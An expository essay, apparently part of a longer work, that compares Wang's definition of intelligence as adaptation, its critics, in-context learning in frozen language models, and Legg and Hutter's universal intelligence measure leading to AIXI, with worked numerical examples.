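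Wang also says that adaptation is an attempt, not a result. Suppose a farmer decides to plant late after ten wet springs in a row, but the eleventh is dry and the crop fails. The decision was still adaptive in Wang's sense, because it followed from past experience, which was all the farmer had to go on. This sense is broader than the usual one, in which an adaptive change tends to improve things. An observer can therefore recognise adaptation without waiting for the outcome, but needs to know why the system changed, which may be hard to find out for a machine with billions of weights.

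### Intelligence as a slope

If intelligence is adaptation, a test of what a system can do today measures the wrong thing. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests measuring how fast the system improves. Let *S*(*t*) be its problem-solving ability at time *t*. Its intelligence is then closer to the slope of that curve,

$$S'(t) = \lim_{t_0 \to t} \frac{S(t) - S(t_0)}{t - t_0}$$

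A chess program that scores 95 out of 100 on a test in January and 95 again a year later has a slope of zero. A beginner who goes from 10 to 34 in the same year has a slope of 2 points a month. The beginner would lose every game to the program, but by Wang's measure the beginner has some intelligence and the program has none. Any other expert, human or machine, that has stopped improving also has no intelligence by this measure.

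In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018) distinguish four ways a system's ability can change over time. The ability of traditional software stays constant. In most machine learning, ability rises and then levels off. For example, a network might go from 10 to 50 in its first month of training, then to 70, 80 and 85, gaining half as much each month. By the tenth month it gains less than a tenth of a point. The systems they want to build improve at a steady rate without limit. They consider the fourth kind only a conceptual possibility. In it, both ability and its rate of growth increase exponentially, as people who expect a runaway superintelligence imagine. Any of the four systems might be the most capable, depending on when they are compared.

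Wang finds support in the original form of the intelligence quotient, which divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 120 had learned as much as an average twelve-year-old. *Intelligence as adaptation*, also from Wang's online book, interprets this as a rate of learning. Babies start with very similar abilities, so a child who can do more at ten must have learned faster. Machines can start with very different abilities. If two programs both score 80 after ten months, one may have started at zero and gained 8 points a month, while the other may have started at 80. A single test can't tell them apart. Wang would say the two have the same skill but differ in intelligence.

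This is a good argument against giving IQ tests to machines, but the slope has problems too. The slope depends on the scale. If one pupil rises from 40 to 60 on a spelling test and another from 97 to 100, the points alone don't show who learned more, because the last three words may have been by far the hardest. A pupil who already has full marks can't show any improvement. The measure also conflicts with Wang's point about attempts. The farmer who planted late was adapting, but the farm did worse, so the slope for that year was negative.

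Wang does not treat the slope as a finished test, since he only assumes that someone has found a reasonable *S*. He thinks comparing systems is more fundamental than measuring them. If a system is more intelligent than 70 percent of those compared with it, 70 can serve as its "IQ" for now. He also considers the slope roughly constant over a system's life, because it reflects a built-in ability to learn, whereas skills come mainly from experience. Here he partly agrees with the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

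### The argument from a changing world

The usual case for making adaptation a condition of intelligence starts from what the world is like. Put together from Wang's and Thórisson's versions, it goes roughly as follows:

1. The world keeps changing in ways that nobody can fully predict.
2. No designer can therefore give a system the right response to everything it will meet.
3. A fixed system has only the responses that its design or training gave it, so sooner or later it will fail, and it will fail again whenever the same situation returns.
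4. A system that changes with experience can correct itself.
5. Intelligence includes the ability to keep succeeding in such a world.

It follows that a fixed system can't be intelligent.

The first two premises are hard to deny. Thórisson's example is an hour's walk through a city, which involves so many interacting variables that nobody could work out a response to each combination and store them in a table. Even if only 100 yes-or-no facts about the street mattered, the table would need about 10³⁰ rows.

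The third premise is weaker than it looks, because a fixed rule, unlike a lookup table, can handle cases that nobody listed in advance. A pocket calculator can add two numbers that nobody has added before, without any experience. The number of possible situations therefore doesn't show that a fixed system must fail unless the situations also differ in ways that require a new rule. Thórisson says that novelty comes in degrees, and that today's scenes are often much like yesterday's. How soon a fixed system fails depends on how general its rules are. A mechanical toy might last a minute in the street, and a well-designed robot much longer.

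The fourth premise is also modest. *Intelligence as adaptation* appeals to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that no reasoning can guarantee that the future will resemble the past, or even make it probable. A system that learns from the past therefore has no guarantee of success. When the world changes unpredictably, there is still "some hope" for it, while a fixed system is "completely hopeless". This seems too harsh, since a fixed system will do fine if its rules happen to cover the change, but over a long enough period the learner does have better prospects.

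Much of the dispute depends on the last premise, which is about success. If adaptation matters because it keeps a system successful, then it is a means to performance, and someone who defines intelligence as performance can accept the whole argument. Legg and Hutter more or less do this when they leave "adapt" out of their definition. Wang therefore needs a further reason to include adaptation in the definition itself. He argues that a definition that includes every capable program would count ordinary software as intelligent, which goes against common usage and gives AI researchers no new goal.

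Wang concedes that adaptation can be a handicap. In a world that is stable or changes in a regular cycle, an instinctive system is simpler and more efficient, and the flexibility of an intelligent one "can only make things worse". In the coin-guessing game with fair coins, a player who learns from experience might see two heads come up three times running, switch from guessing one to guessing two, and lose about 25 cents a round until switching back, while a player who never learns loses nothing. Learning doesn't help either if the world changes with no pattern at all. By Wang's account, intelligence beats instinct only between these extremes, where things change but not too fast or too radically.

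This concession separates intelligence from performance more sharply than most of Wang's critics do. It also means that we can't tell how intelligent a system is by counting its successes unless we know what sort of environment it had them in.

### Learners, experts and species

Suppose a ten-year-old takes up chess and goes from 10 points to 40 in a year, while her teacher stays at 80. If we read the slope literally, the child is intelligent and the teacher is not, which hardly anyone would say. The teacher has stopped improving at chess but could presumably still learn other things, such as Portuguese.

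The psychologist H. Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", a definition included in Legg and Hutter's collection. Someone can have this capacity without using it. The child is using hers and the teacher currently isn't, so the slope of their chess scores compares how much they are learning rather than how much they could learn. Giving both of them an unfamiliar game would be fairer, though the teacher's knowledge of other games would still be an advantage.

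Wang's definition, when he states it in full, also begins with the word "capacity". In a commentary on Wang, *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Rapaport (2020) passes on Daniel Schlegel's remark that without this word, an action would stop being intelligent as soon as the agent understood the task so well that it no longer had to adapt. With the word included, the chess teacher still counts as intelligent, but a chess network whose makers have permanently ended its training does not. They could perhaps start the training again, but then the capacity to learn belongs to the network together with the training program, not to the network alone.

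A skilled person who can't form new memories is a harder case. If the doctor from the night shift had a brain injury that made her forget new experiences within a few minutes, she would still know her medicine. During a consultation she would listen, make a guess, and drop it when a test result contradicted it. By the next morning she would not recognize the patient. Her slope from month to month would be zero, the same as that of a program for sorting lists, but it would be absurd to conclude that she has no intelligence.

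A defender of adaptation can answer that she does adapt, from one minute to the next. That is true, and it may show that some adaptation is necessary, because a doctor who couldn't use what the patient said ten seconds ago couldn't diagnose anything. But the verdict then depends on the length of time one chooses, and neither Wang's definition nor the LessWrong author's specifies one. A measure of slope also leaves out what she learned before the injury, which is much of what makes her a good doctor.

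Evolution raises the opposite difficulty, because a species can have a positive slope even if no member of it ever learns. Over millions of years, many lineages have become far better at finding food and avoiding predators. To exclude evolution, Wang has to require that the changes happen within one system's lifetime and come from its experience. In his account, evolutionary changes arise independently of experience, and experience only later determines which of them survive. They also tend to be more abrupt, and a bad one usually kills the individual. Wang, Liu and Dougherty therefore prefer to keep the word "intelligence" for individuals.

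The distinction is useful, but it can't rest on chance. A child with a bunch of keys may try them at random until one opens the door, and then remember which it was. That is also blind variation followed by selection, yet we would call it learning. Unlike in evolution, the child survives the failures and keeps the result. The LessWrong author requires adaptivity only in the process and so has no reason to exclude evolution, whereas Wang requires the product itself to adapt.

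### A language model with frozen weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, uses billions of numerical weights to calculate what text should come next. Training sets those weights, and the developer usually freezes them afterward, so conversations don't change them. The model therefore appears to be a fixed system that learned a great deal during training and has now stopped learning.

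Yet such a model often improves during a conversation. Suppose a user invents a small language and asks for a translation of "the red dog sleeps". The model can only guess. If the user then gives ten sentences with their translations and asks again, the model may well get it right. This is **in-context learning**, in which a model improves within one session by using what it has just read, while its stored weights stay the same. It works because the model calculates each new piece of text from everything in the session so far. The second time the user asks, the input includes the ten examples, so the same weights produce a different answer. In a new session, the input no longer includes the examples, so the model has to guess again.

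There is a strong case for calling this adaptation, because experience has changed the model's answer to the same question and the new answer is better. Frozen weights don't by themselves rule this out. The player who counts coin tosses also learns while following one unchanging policy. Wang's own program, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), is built similarly. Its grammar, inference rules and control routines are mostly fixed, while the content of its memory changes. *Intelligence as adaptation* even allows that a computer's lifelong behaviour might follow entirely from its initial state and its experience. Such a computer can still be adaptive if it solves the same problem differently at different points in its life, as a language model does within a session.

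The case against calling a frozen model adaptive is that it keeps nothing it learns between sessions. For Wang, the mark of computation is that a system returns to the same initial state after each run, and a frozen model does this whenever someone opens a new conversation. If a thousand users teach it the same invented language, it starts from scratch each time. Suppose it translates 40 percent of sentences correctly without examples and 70 percent after reading ten. The average slope of its accuracy is 3 percentage points per example during the session, but zero over the year. A session can also hold only a limited amount of text, so the improvement can't continue indefinitely.

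One can also doubt that the model learns anything new within the session, since the examples may only show it which of its existing skills to apply. An invented vocabulary helps to test this, because the words can't have been in the training data and the model must get them from the examples. The model may still have acquired the general skill of translating from examples during training. But an adult who picks up the invented language quickly after years of learning others also relies on a skill acquired earlier, and we still call that learning.

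Besides change, Wang's definition requires a system to handle tasks that can arrive at any moment and to divide its limited time among them. In an ordinary chat, the model runs only when the user sends a message, and it answers one message at a time. So a person could accept in-context learning as adaptation and still deny that a chatbot is intelligent in Wang's sense.

Like the injured doctor, the frozen model gained most of its knowledge in a period that is now over, and it can use what has just happened but can't retain it. Anyone who calls the doctor adaptive because of how she handles one consultation should say the same of the model because of how it handles one session. In-context learning is adaptation in the ordinary sense, but it is short-lived. Developers can make it last longer by letting the model save notes and reread them in later sessions. The weights are still frozen, but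 the model together with its notes can improve from month to month.

This matters to the recent argument over whether machines already have general intelligence. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are now generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Gignac and Szodorai (2024) had concluded in *Defining Intelligence* that the evidence pointed more to artificial "achievement and expertise" than to artificial intelligence. The models improved a great deal in between, so the two verdicts concern different systems. But better scores alone would not persuade someone who shares Wang's distinction between skill and intelligence. For that person, or for Xu, who considers adaptation indispensable, the model has to learn, and the central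 issue is whether in-context learning is enough.

### What other researchers made of Wang's definition

Wang's view has more support than its distance from mainstream AI might suggest. In a survey about definitions of intelligence that Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis reported on in 2018, more than 58.6 percent of the 567 respondents agreed with Wang's. This shows that the definition appeals to many people who think about the subject, but not what share of AI researchers accept it. The open invitation in CPS-VO's *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"* asked for opinions from "a cross sector of professionals", and people with strong views on definitions were presumably more likely to reply. Someone who agrees with Wang's definition may also agree with a rival one.

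Monett, Lewis and Thórisson then edited a set of commentaries on Wang's article, which the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published in 2020. Thórisson wrote the most favorable one, calling Wang's definition the most important to date. For Thórisson, the core of intelligence is figuring things out, which means producing new programs for situations that no existing program covers. Ordinary software can't do this. Thórisson thinks people stop calling a technique "AI" once it is in common use because it was only ever ordinary software.

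Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree that coping with too little knowledge is a mark of intelligence, but want success at tasks to count for more. They describe two kinds of system that Wang's definition might leave out. A "Resilient Expert" has such rich knowledge and so many backup methods that it hardly ever runs short of knowledge. Their example is the honeybee, which navigates by landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light on cloudy days, and its own speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" is brilliant at something difficult and helpless elsewhere, like a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably get fed or dressed. They add that most of us are Fragile Geniuses, since few people could find food or build a shelter without the knowledge and technology others provide.

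The bee is a less clear example than they suggest, because a bee that uses landmarks has to learn where they are. The composer is a bigger problem for Wang. In his 2022 paper, Wang in effect answers that problem-solving ability is real and valuable but is better called "skill" or "expertise". This keeps the definition consistent, but it excludes cases that people confidently call "intelligence", and Wang himself says that a good definition should stay close to common usage.

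Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepts Wang's definition as "a" definition but not "the" definition. He favours a "big tent", in which researchers with different aims and definitions work side by side. He also doubts that Wang's sentence is exact enough to stand alone, since readers need two and a half pages of explanation to understand "insufficient knowledge and resources", and "adapt to its environment" doesn't specify what a system must believe or do. The criticism is fair, because Wang's definition depends largely on the three conditions, which the sentence doesn't mention.

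Wang and Stone disagree less than they seem to about whether AI should include several definitions. Wang also thinks that several working definitions have value, but he rejects the hope that they will all fit together. He compares them to views of Mount Lu, which a Chinese poet described as a range from one direction and a cliff from another. Just as those views can't be assembled into one, a system built to copy the brain, one built to solve hard problems and one built to adapt will need different designs. Stone would reply that a single field can accommodate these differences.

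Rapaport objects to Wang's contrast between intelligence and computation, which relies heavily on the idea that programs do things in a predetermined, correct way. He points out that AI researchers have used heuristics from the beginning, and that these are exact procedures for finding a good enough answer. A program can therefore cope with limited time and knowledge and still be an ordinary algorithm. Rapaport would prefer to define AI as "computational cognition", the study of how much of perception, learning, reasoning and other cognition a computer can carry out. Wang accepts that his own system runs on algorithms. He claims only that none of them is an algorithm *for* a particular problem, because the system puts together a new sequence of steps each time, depending on its experience. If so, intelligent and instinctive systems both compute, and they differ in whether a lasting record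 of experience affects the answer.

*John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (Sutton, 2020) instead uses a definition from one of the founders of AI: "Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." This definition does not include learning. By its standard, a system that learns will often be more intelligent because it achieves more, but a system that achieved just as much without learning would be just as intelligent.

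## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, step by step

McCarthy's definition, which counts achievement but not learning, is one of five that Legg and Hutter list as clearly connected to their own. Unlike McCarthy, they turned the idea into a formula, which gives every agent a single score called its universal intelligence, or Υ (the Greek letter upsilon). They had to choose what to count and how much weight to give it, and each choice excludes something.

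### From learning to "a wide range of environments"

Legg and Hutter's sentence about achieving goals first appeared in a two-page conference paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005). There they took the experts' emphasis on learning and adaptation as a sign that the environment is partly unknown. They concluded that intelligence must be about coping with many possible situations rather than a few particular ones.

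Legg and Hutter (2006) supported this in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* with six expert definitions, four of which mention learning, adapting or adjusting. The full article, submitted that September and published in November 2007, uses ten. Legg and Hutter had been gathering definitions for years, but their collection of about 70 came out in June 2007, two years after the sentence it supports.

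In the collection, Legg and Hutter name three recurring features: interaction with an environment, success at a goal, and adaptation to different goals and environments. They leave out the word "adapt" when they combine the three into one sentence because they consider adaptation implicit.

A small example shows why this is plausible. Suppose that in one environment the left button always gives a reward and the right one never does, and that in another the reverse is true. The agent can't tell which environment it is in before it presses a button. An agent that always presses left gets every reward in the first and none in the second. An agent that tries one button and switches if it gets no reward misses at most one reward in either environment, which no fixed system can match.

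The measure doesn't capture everything in the collected definitions, though. One of them, Roger Schank's "Intelligence means getting better over time", is close to Wang's slope. An agent that starts out with the right habits and never improves would fail Schank's definition but could still score well on Legg and Hutter's measure.

The experts' definitions are better read as an argument for the formula than as its source. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from a ranking of agents in Hutter's work on AIXI, which placed AIXI at the top. Hutter first presented the theory behind AIXI in 2000, according to *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Legg explains in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), that anyone who wants to call such a ranking a definition of intelligence has to show how it relates to what people mean by the word. He and Hutter therefore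 started again from the experts' definitions and worked towards the formula.

### Histories, policies and goals

An agent and its environment interact in cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action *a*, and the environment returns an observation *o* and a reward *r*. This produces a history:

$$a_1 o_1 r_1\, a_2 o_2 r_2\, a_3 o_3 r_3 \ldots$$

In the 2007 article the environment goes first, which makes no important difference. The possible actions and observations come from finite lists, so that an agent can't take in or give out unlimited information in one cycle. The reward is a fraction between 0 and 1. An agent in a room might receive "cold" with a reward of 0, "warm" with 1, or "hot" with 0.3.

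The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each possible next action for every history. If the policy involves no chance, one action has probability 1 after each history. Legg and Hutter don't restrict how the agent arrives at these probabilities, so the agent could be a program, a person pushing buttons, or a mathematical function that no computer can calculate.

They describe the environment, μ, in the same way, by the probability of each observation and reward given everything that has happened so far. In the coin game with fair coins, μ gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ after the guess "one", and with probability ¼ after the guess "two".

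Legg and Hutter chose to make the reward part of the environment instead of building the goal into the agent. An agent with a built-in goal could be tested only on that goal, whereas a reward signal lets the same agent be tested on any number of goals. However, the agent then has to find out what the task is as well as how to do it. Legg and Hutter mention the same difficulty in animal experiments, where a rat that fails a test may be unable to solve the problem or may never have discovered which problem it was supposed to solve.

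This set-up also excludes agents without goals. Legg and Hutter accept that such an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe that intelligence and it would have no practical effect.

Legg and Hutter treat rewards as coming from the environment, although the pain of touching a hot stove arises in the person, not the stove. They acknowledge that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that judges the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly, but they include it in the environment for simplicity. They can't let the agent control its own rewards, because the perfect agent would then, like a person taking the perfect drug, give itself the maximum reward forever.

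### Early rewards and late ones

"As much reward as possible" is still ambiguous, because one agent can be ahead early and another later. In Legg and Hutter's example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning an average of 0.2 per cycle, and then knows how to earn 1.0 in every cycle.

| Cycles | Total of the agent that settles early | Total of the agent that explores |
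|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 36 |
| 640 | 576 | 576 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 936 |

Which agent is better depends on how long their performance is measured. Legg and Hutter connect this to an old disagreement about whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can do more now, but the child may learn faster. In their view, solving a hard problem immediately mostly shows experience, and solving it eventually may show very little, since trying an enormous number of solutions often works. They see intelligence as learning as fast as the problem allows, so a measure of it should favour fast learners without setting the same deadline for every task.

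The usual solution in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, is to discount future rewards. A reward that arrives *i* cycles from now counts for γ*ⁱ* of its value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and 0.004 if it is a hundred away. In effect, the agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) cycles ahead, which is 20 in this case.

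Discounting ranks the two agents, but the ranking depends on γ. The explorer scores higher only if γ is above roughly 0.998, which means looking about 600 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence that didn't vary with γ. They also point out that no fixed horizon is long enough for every task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

They considered a discount of 1/*i*², which has the attractive property that an agent looks further ahead as it gets older. (They suggest that people of *k* years rarely plan for much more than the next *k* years.) In the end they chose something simpler, and admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's value in an environment is then just its expected total reward, with no discount:

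$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

where **E** stands for the average over everything that might happen when π meets μ.

Some restriction is necessary, because otherwise the total may not exist. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023), which allows negative rewards, gives the example of an environment that pays −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on, whatever the agent does. The running total alternates between −1 and 0 and never settles. Legg and Hutter's rewards can't be negative, so their totals can't alternate like this, but without a limit they could grow forever. The agent that earns 0.9 in every cycle and the explorer would both have infinite totals, so we couldn't say which was larger.

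The limit excludes any environment that gives a constant positive reward forever, because even a millionth per cycle would eventually add up to more than 1. Every environment must therefore stop giving rewards or give smaller and smaller ones, so the two agents' environment needs rescaling. If it gives a hundredth of the original rewards and ends after 100 cycles, the agent that settles early receives a total of 0.90 and the explorer 0.36. If it gives a thousandth and ends after 1,000 cycles, they receive 0.900 and 0.936. These are two different environments, and both count towards the measure.

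Legg says in his thesis that every possible preference about timing is in effect represented somewhere among the environments. This removes γ from the formula, but the choice remains, because the value of patience now depends on how much weight the environments that give reward quickly get compared with those that give it slowly.

### Which environments count

The "wide range" of environments should be as wide as possible, but Legg and Hutter rejected the widest set, every environment that probabilities can describe, because it is too large. Most of these environments have no finite description, so nobody could run a test in them, and most have so little structure that an agent couldn't learn anything from them.

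They therefore include only computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities some program can calculate. There are infinitely many of these, with no upper limit on their complexity. A computable environment can also involve chance, as with a fair coin. No program can predict a particular run of tosses, but a very short one can give the probability of each side as one half.

A universe whose laws no computer could simulate would fall outside the measure. Legg and Hutter reply that physicists have found no such law. Quantum computers, for instance, may be faster at some tasks, but they can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute eventually. If the universe is uncomputable after all, Legg and Hutter expect a computable approximation to be accurate enough that an agent that copes with the computable environments would also cope with the real universe.

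Breadth is meant to separate a person from a specialised machine. If the rules of chess changed, the world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

### Occam's razor

The next step is to combine an agent's results in all these environments into one number. Some environments must count for more than others, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights, however small, would add up to infinity.

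Legg and Hutter approached the problem from the agent's point of view. An agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and many environments are consistent with any finite history. It needs a principle for choosing between them, and the usual one is Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

Intelligence tests depend on this principle without mentioning it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. But the formula

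$$2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$$

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and then gives 58. It is really 2*k* plus 2(*k* − 1)(*k* − 2)(*k* − 3)(*k* − 4), and the added part is zero for the first four numbers. Multiplying the added part by something else gives another formula that fits, so the four numbers leave infinitely many continuations open. The examiner marks 10 as correct because it follows from the simplest rule.

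Another of their examples distinguishes good judgement from good luck. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?" If you say yes, he gives you the note, and if you say no, he keeps it. He then does the same with the next note. After twelve rounds, any sensible person will say yes every time. But in the thirteenth round, he will shoot anyone who says yes. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no then and survive.

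Saying yes is still the intelligent choice, and weighting by simplicity delivers that verdict. Suppose each note is worth 0.05, so that all twenty add up to 1, and that the deadly game takes ten more bits to describe than an ordinary game in which yes always pays. After twelve rounds both games fit everything that has happened. Saying no in round thirteen costs 0.05 in the ordinary game. In the deadly one it saves the last seven notes, worth 0.35. But ten extra bits reduce the deadly game's weight to 1/1,024 of the other's, so the saving counts for only about 0.0003. Yes is better by a factor of nearly 150. (Rewards can't fall below zero, so being shot counts only as losing seven notes.)

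Legg and Hutter judge an agent by how well it does on average, over environments in which simple patterns usually continue. They don't require it to succeed in every situation, and in some cases they would rather see sound reasoning than success. This makes their view less purely about results than it sounds.

The agent doesn't always have to follow the simplest explanation, because, as Legg adds in the thesis, many slightly more complex explanations can outweigh it if they agree. If one 10-bit explanation supports going left and five 12-bit explanations support going right, the five together have 1.25 times the weight of the one.

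Weighting problems by simplicity also lets Legg and Hutter answer an objection based on the "no free lunch" theorems. Roughly, these theorems show that all strategies do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter mention a critic who concluded that universal intelligence was impossible. They reply that the standard versions of the theorems assume every problem counts equally, and their measure does not.

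### Complexity is not difficulty

Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't give hard environments the most weight, as many exams do with hard questions. They also argue that a complex environment isn't necessarily a difficult one, even though some psychologists define intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. Their example is an immensely complicated environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does. The agent will probably never be able to predict what it will see next, but it can't fail, and doing nothing is as good as any other policy.

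Legg and Hutter consider a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. By that standard, the complicated environment is as easy as possible, because its structure has nothing to do with the goal.

Legg and Hutter nevertheless weight environments by complexity, because Occam's razor applies to explanations of the world, not to plans for succeeding in it. Two environments that always give full reward are equally easy, even if one has a 10-bit description and the other a 1,000-bit description. But an agent that has seen nothing yet should consider the first far more likely, and the measure is supposed to give higher scores to agents that judge such likelihoods correctly.

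*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) lists as a recurrent problem the measure's use of this kind of weighting to select environments, instead of an actual measure of difficulty. Legg allows that weighting environments by the complexity of their simplest good solution "may have some merit", and that a similar idea can work well in practice when a program combines the advice of several predictors. The objection matters most when building a test, because environments that give every agent the same reward take up part of the total weight without helping to show which agent is better.

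### Putting the formula together

To apply Occam's razor, Legg and Hutter needed a number for the complexity of an environment. They use its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(μ), which is essentially the length of the shortest program that computes the environment's probabilities. (The length depends on the reference machine.) The weight of an environment is then

$$2^{-K(\mu)}$$

so each extra bit halves it, as in Solomonoff's predictor. One can picture someone tossing a coin to write a program at random, who produces any particular 10-bit program once in 1,024 attempts.

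Universal intelligence is the agent's value in each environment, multiplied by the environment's weight and added up over the set *E* of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Each part of the formula except the weight corresponds to something in their sentence. π is the agent, *V* is its ability to achieve, the rewards of each μ represent its goals, and *E* is the wide range of environments. The weight comes from Occam's razor, which hardly any of the experts' definitions mention.

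The effect of the weights is easiest to see with only three environments instead of infinitely many:

| Complexity of environment | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Υ** | | **about 0.001** | **about 0.075** |

The specialist performs perfectly in the most complex environment, where the generalist does poorly, but its total score is about a seventy-fifth of the generalist's. The full measure also favors success in simpler environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the rest almost completely determine an agent's score.

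Υ is an absolute number, whereas an IQ score places a person within a population. A relative score would be awkward for machines, because the population changes every time someone builds a better machine. But no program can calculate *K* for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) offers a computable substitute.

The formula doesn't refer to the agent's memory, speed or size. Legg and Hutter wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But the measure does favor agents that learn from less experience. Since the rewards in every environment have to run out or dwindle, an agent that needs many cycles to learn loses reward that it can't get back.

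When Legg and Hutter presented the measure at conferences, the most common complaint was that it was obviously wrong, though nobody could tell them why. The next most common was that everybody already knew it. They concede that the formula follows fairly directly if one accepts reinforcement learning as the general description of an intelligent agent. So that is the assumption to question, and the mathematics adds little to it except the weights.

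### Ranking simple agents

Legg and Hutter tested the formula by checking whether it ranks a series of agents sensibly. The lowest-ranked agent acts at random, and only an agent that was trying to fail should do worse. The random agent gets some reward, because some environments reward any action, but it never takes advantage of even the simplest pattern.

Deep Blue also scores very low. Its value in the chess environment is high, but that environment has little weight because chess takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue performs poorly in all other environments. Fievet (2005), in *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, quotes Legg and Hutter as saying that this low score fits their idea of intelligence as a strong ability to adapt. *A Formal Definition of Intelligence for Artificial Systems*, by Legg and Hutter, similarly describes intelligence as "a highly adaptable and general ability".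 They use adaptability to explain the measure's results, although they left the word out of their definition.

In the thesis, Legg extends the comparison to a program that can learn to predict only two sequences, 0000… and 1111…. Because these sequences are so simple, they carry far more weight than chess, and the program has a higher universal intelligence than Deep Blue. Legg admits that we would intuitively expect the reverse. He replies that such cases arise only with specialized artificial systems, because any human who can play chess can also continue a row of zeros. He also concludes that AI research, by moving from simple general systems to powerful narrow ones, had gone backwards as measured by Υ.

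The verdict on Deep Blue is less exact than it looks, because a policy must specify an action for every possible history, and nobody has said what Deep Blue does outside chess. If it always gave the same reply, it would get the maximum reward in a very simple environment that rewarded that reply.

A basic learner ranks above Deep Blue. It keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. It takes the action with the best record for the current observation 90% of the time and acts at random the rest of the time. Legg and Hutter argue that almost every environment has some structure that such a learner can use, so it should beat both the random agent and Deep Blue.

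The basic learner misses any pattern that involves its own previous action. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with an environment that has two actions, up and down, and nothing to observe. In cycle *k* it pays 2⁻*ᵏ* if the agent's action differs from the one before, and nothing otherwise. The second action is the first that can earn anything, so an agent that alternates perfectly collects

$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \cdots = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

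The basic learner can't discover this, because its table has only one entry for "up" and one for "down", and neither action is better in itself. Legg and Hutter therefore give the next agent a longer memory, so that its table also records the previous action. It now has separate entries for "down after up" and "down after down", and one success with each kind of switch is enough to show it what to do. (It has to ignore the exact size of past rewards. These halve every cycle, so an entry that included them would never come up twice.)

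The expected totals can be worked out if each learner assumes that an untried action pays nothing and tosses a coin when two actions look equally good:

| Agent | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Always repeats one action | 0 |
| Basic learner | about 0.18 |
| Random | 0.25 |
| Learner that remembers its previous action | about 0.28 |
| Perfect alternation | 0.5 |

Longer memory helps, as Legg and Hutter say, but the basic learner does worse here than the random agent. Once it is rewarded for switching from up to down, it attributes the reward to "down" and keeps choosing that, while the random agent still switches half the time. This shows that the ranking rests on a judgement about what usually happens, not on a proof. It doesn't refute the ranking, which concerns the sum over all environments.

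The small advantage of the longer memory also shows how much the timing of rewards matters. Half of all the reward in this environment depends on the second action, which comes before any agent can learn. If the same total were spread evenly over 1,000 cycles, the learner with the longer memory would collect about 95 percent of it and the random agent about 50 percent.

An agent needs foresight as well as memory when it has to give something up now to gain more later. Legg and Hutter's example is a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest, for a reward of 2⁻*ᵏ*⁻⁴ in cycle *k*, or climb, for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in the next cycle and receives 2⁻*ᵏ*, where *k* is the number of that cycle. An agent that always rests receives 1/16 in total, and one that always climbs and slides receives 1/3. Agents that look only at the next reward will stay at the bottom except when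 they climb by accident. An agent that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards will climb, so it ranks higher still.

The sequence can continue with agents that have longer memories and make longer plans. Legg and Hutter concede that, for more complex agents, it is usually hard to establish which of two scores higher.

### AIXI, the upper bound

The top of the scale follows from a rearrangement of the formula. Adding up an agent's weighted values over all environments gives the same result as placing it in one mixed environment, ξ, in which every μ contributes in proportion to its weight:

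$$\Upsilon(\pi) = V_\xi^\pi \qquad \text{where} \qquad \xi = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \mu$$

The agent with the highest universal intelligence is therefore the one that does best in ξ. This agent is AIXI, and ξ corresponds to the mixture in Solomonoff's predictor, but for an agent that acts.

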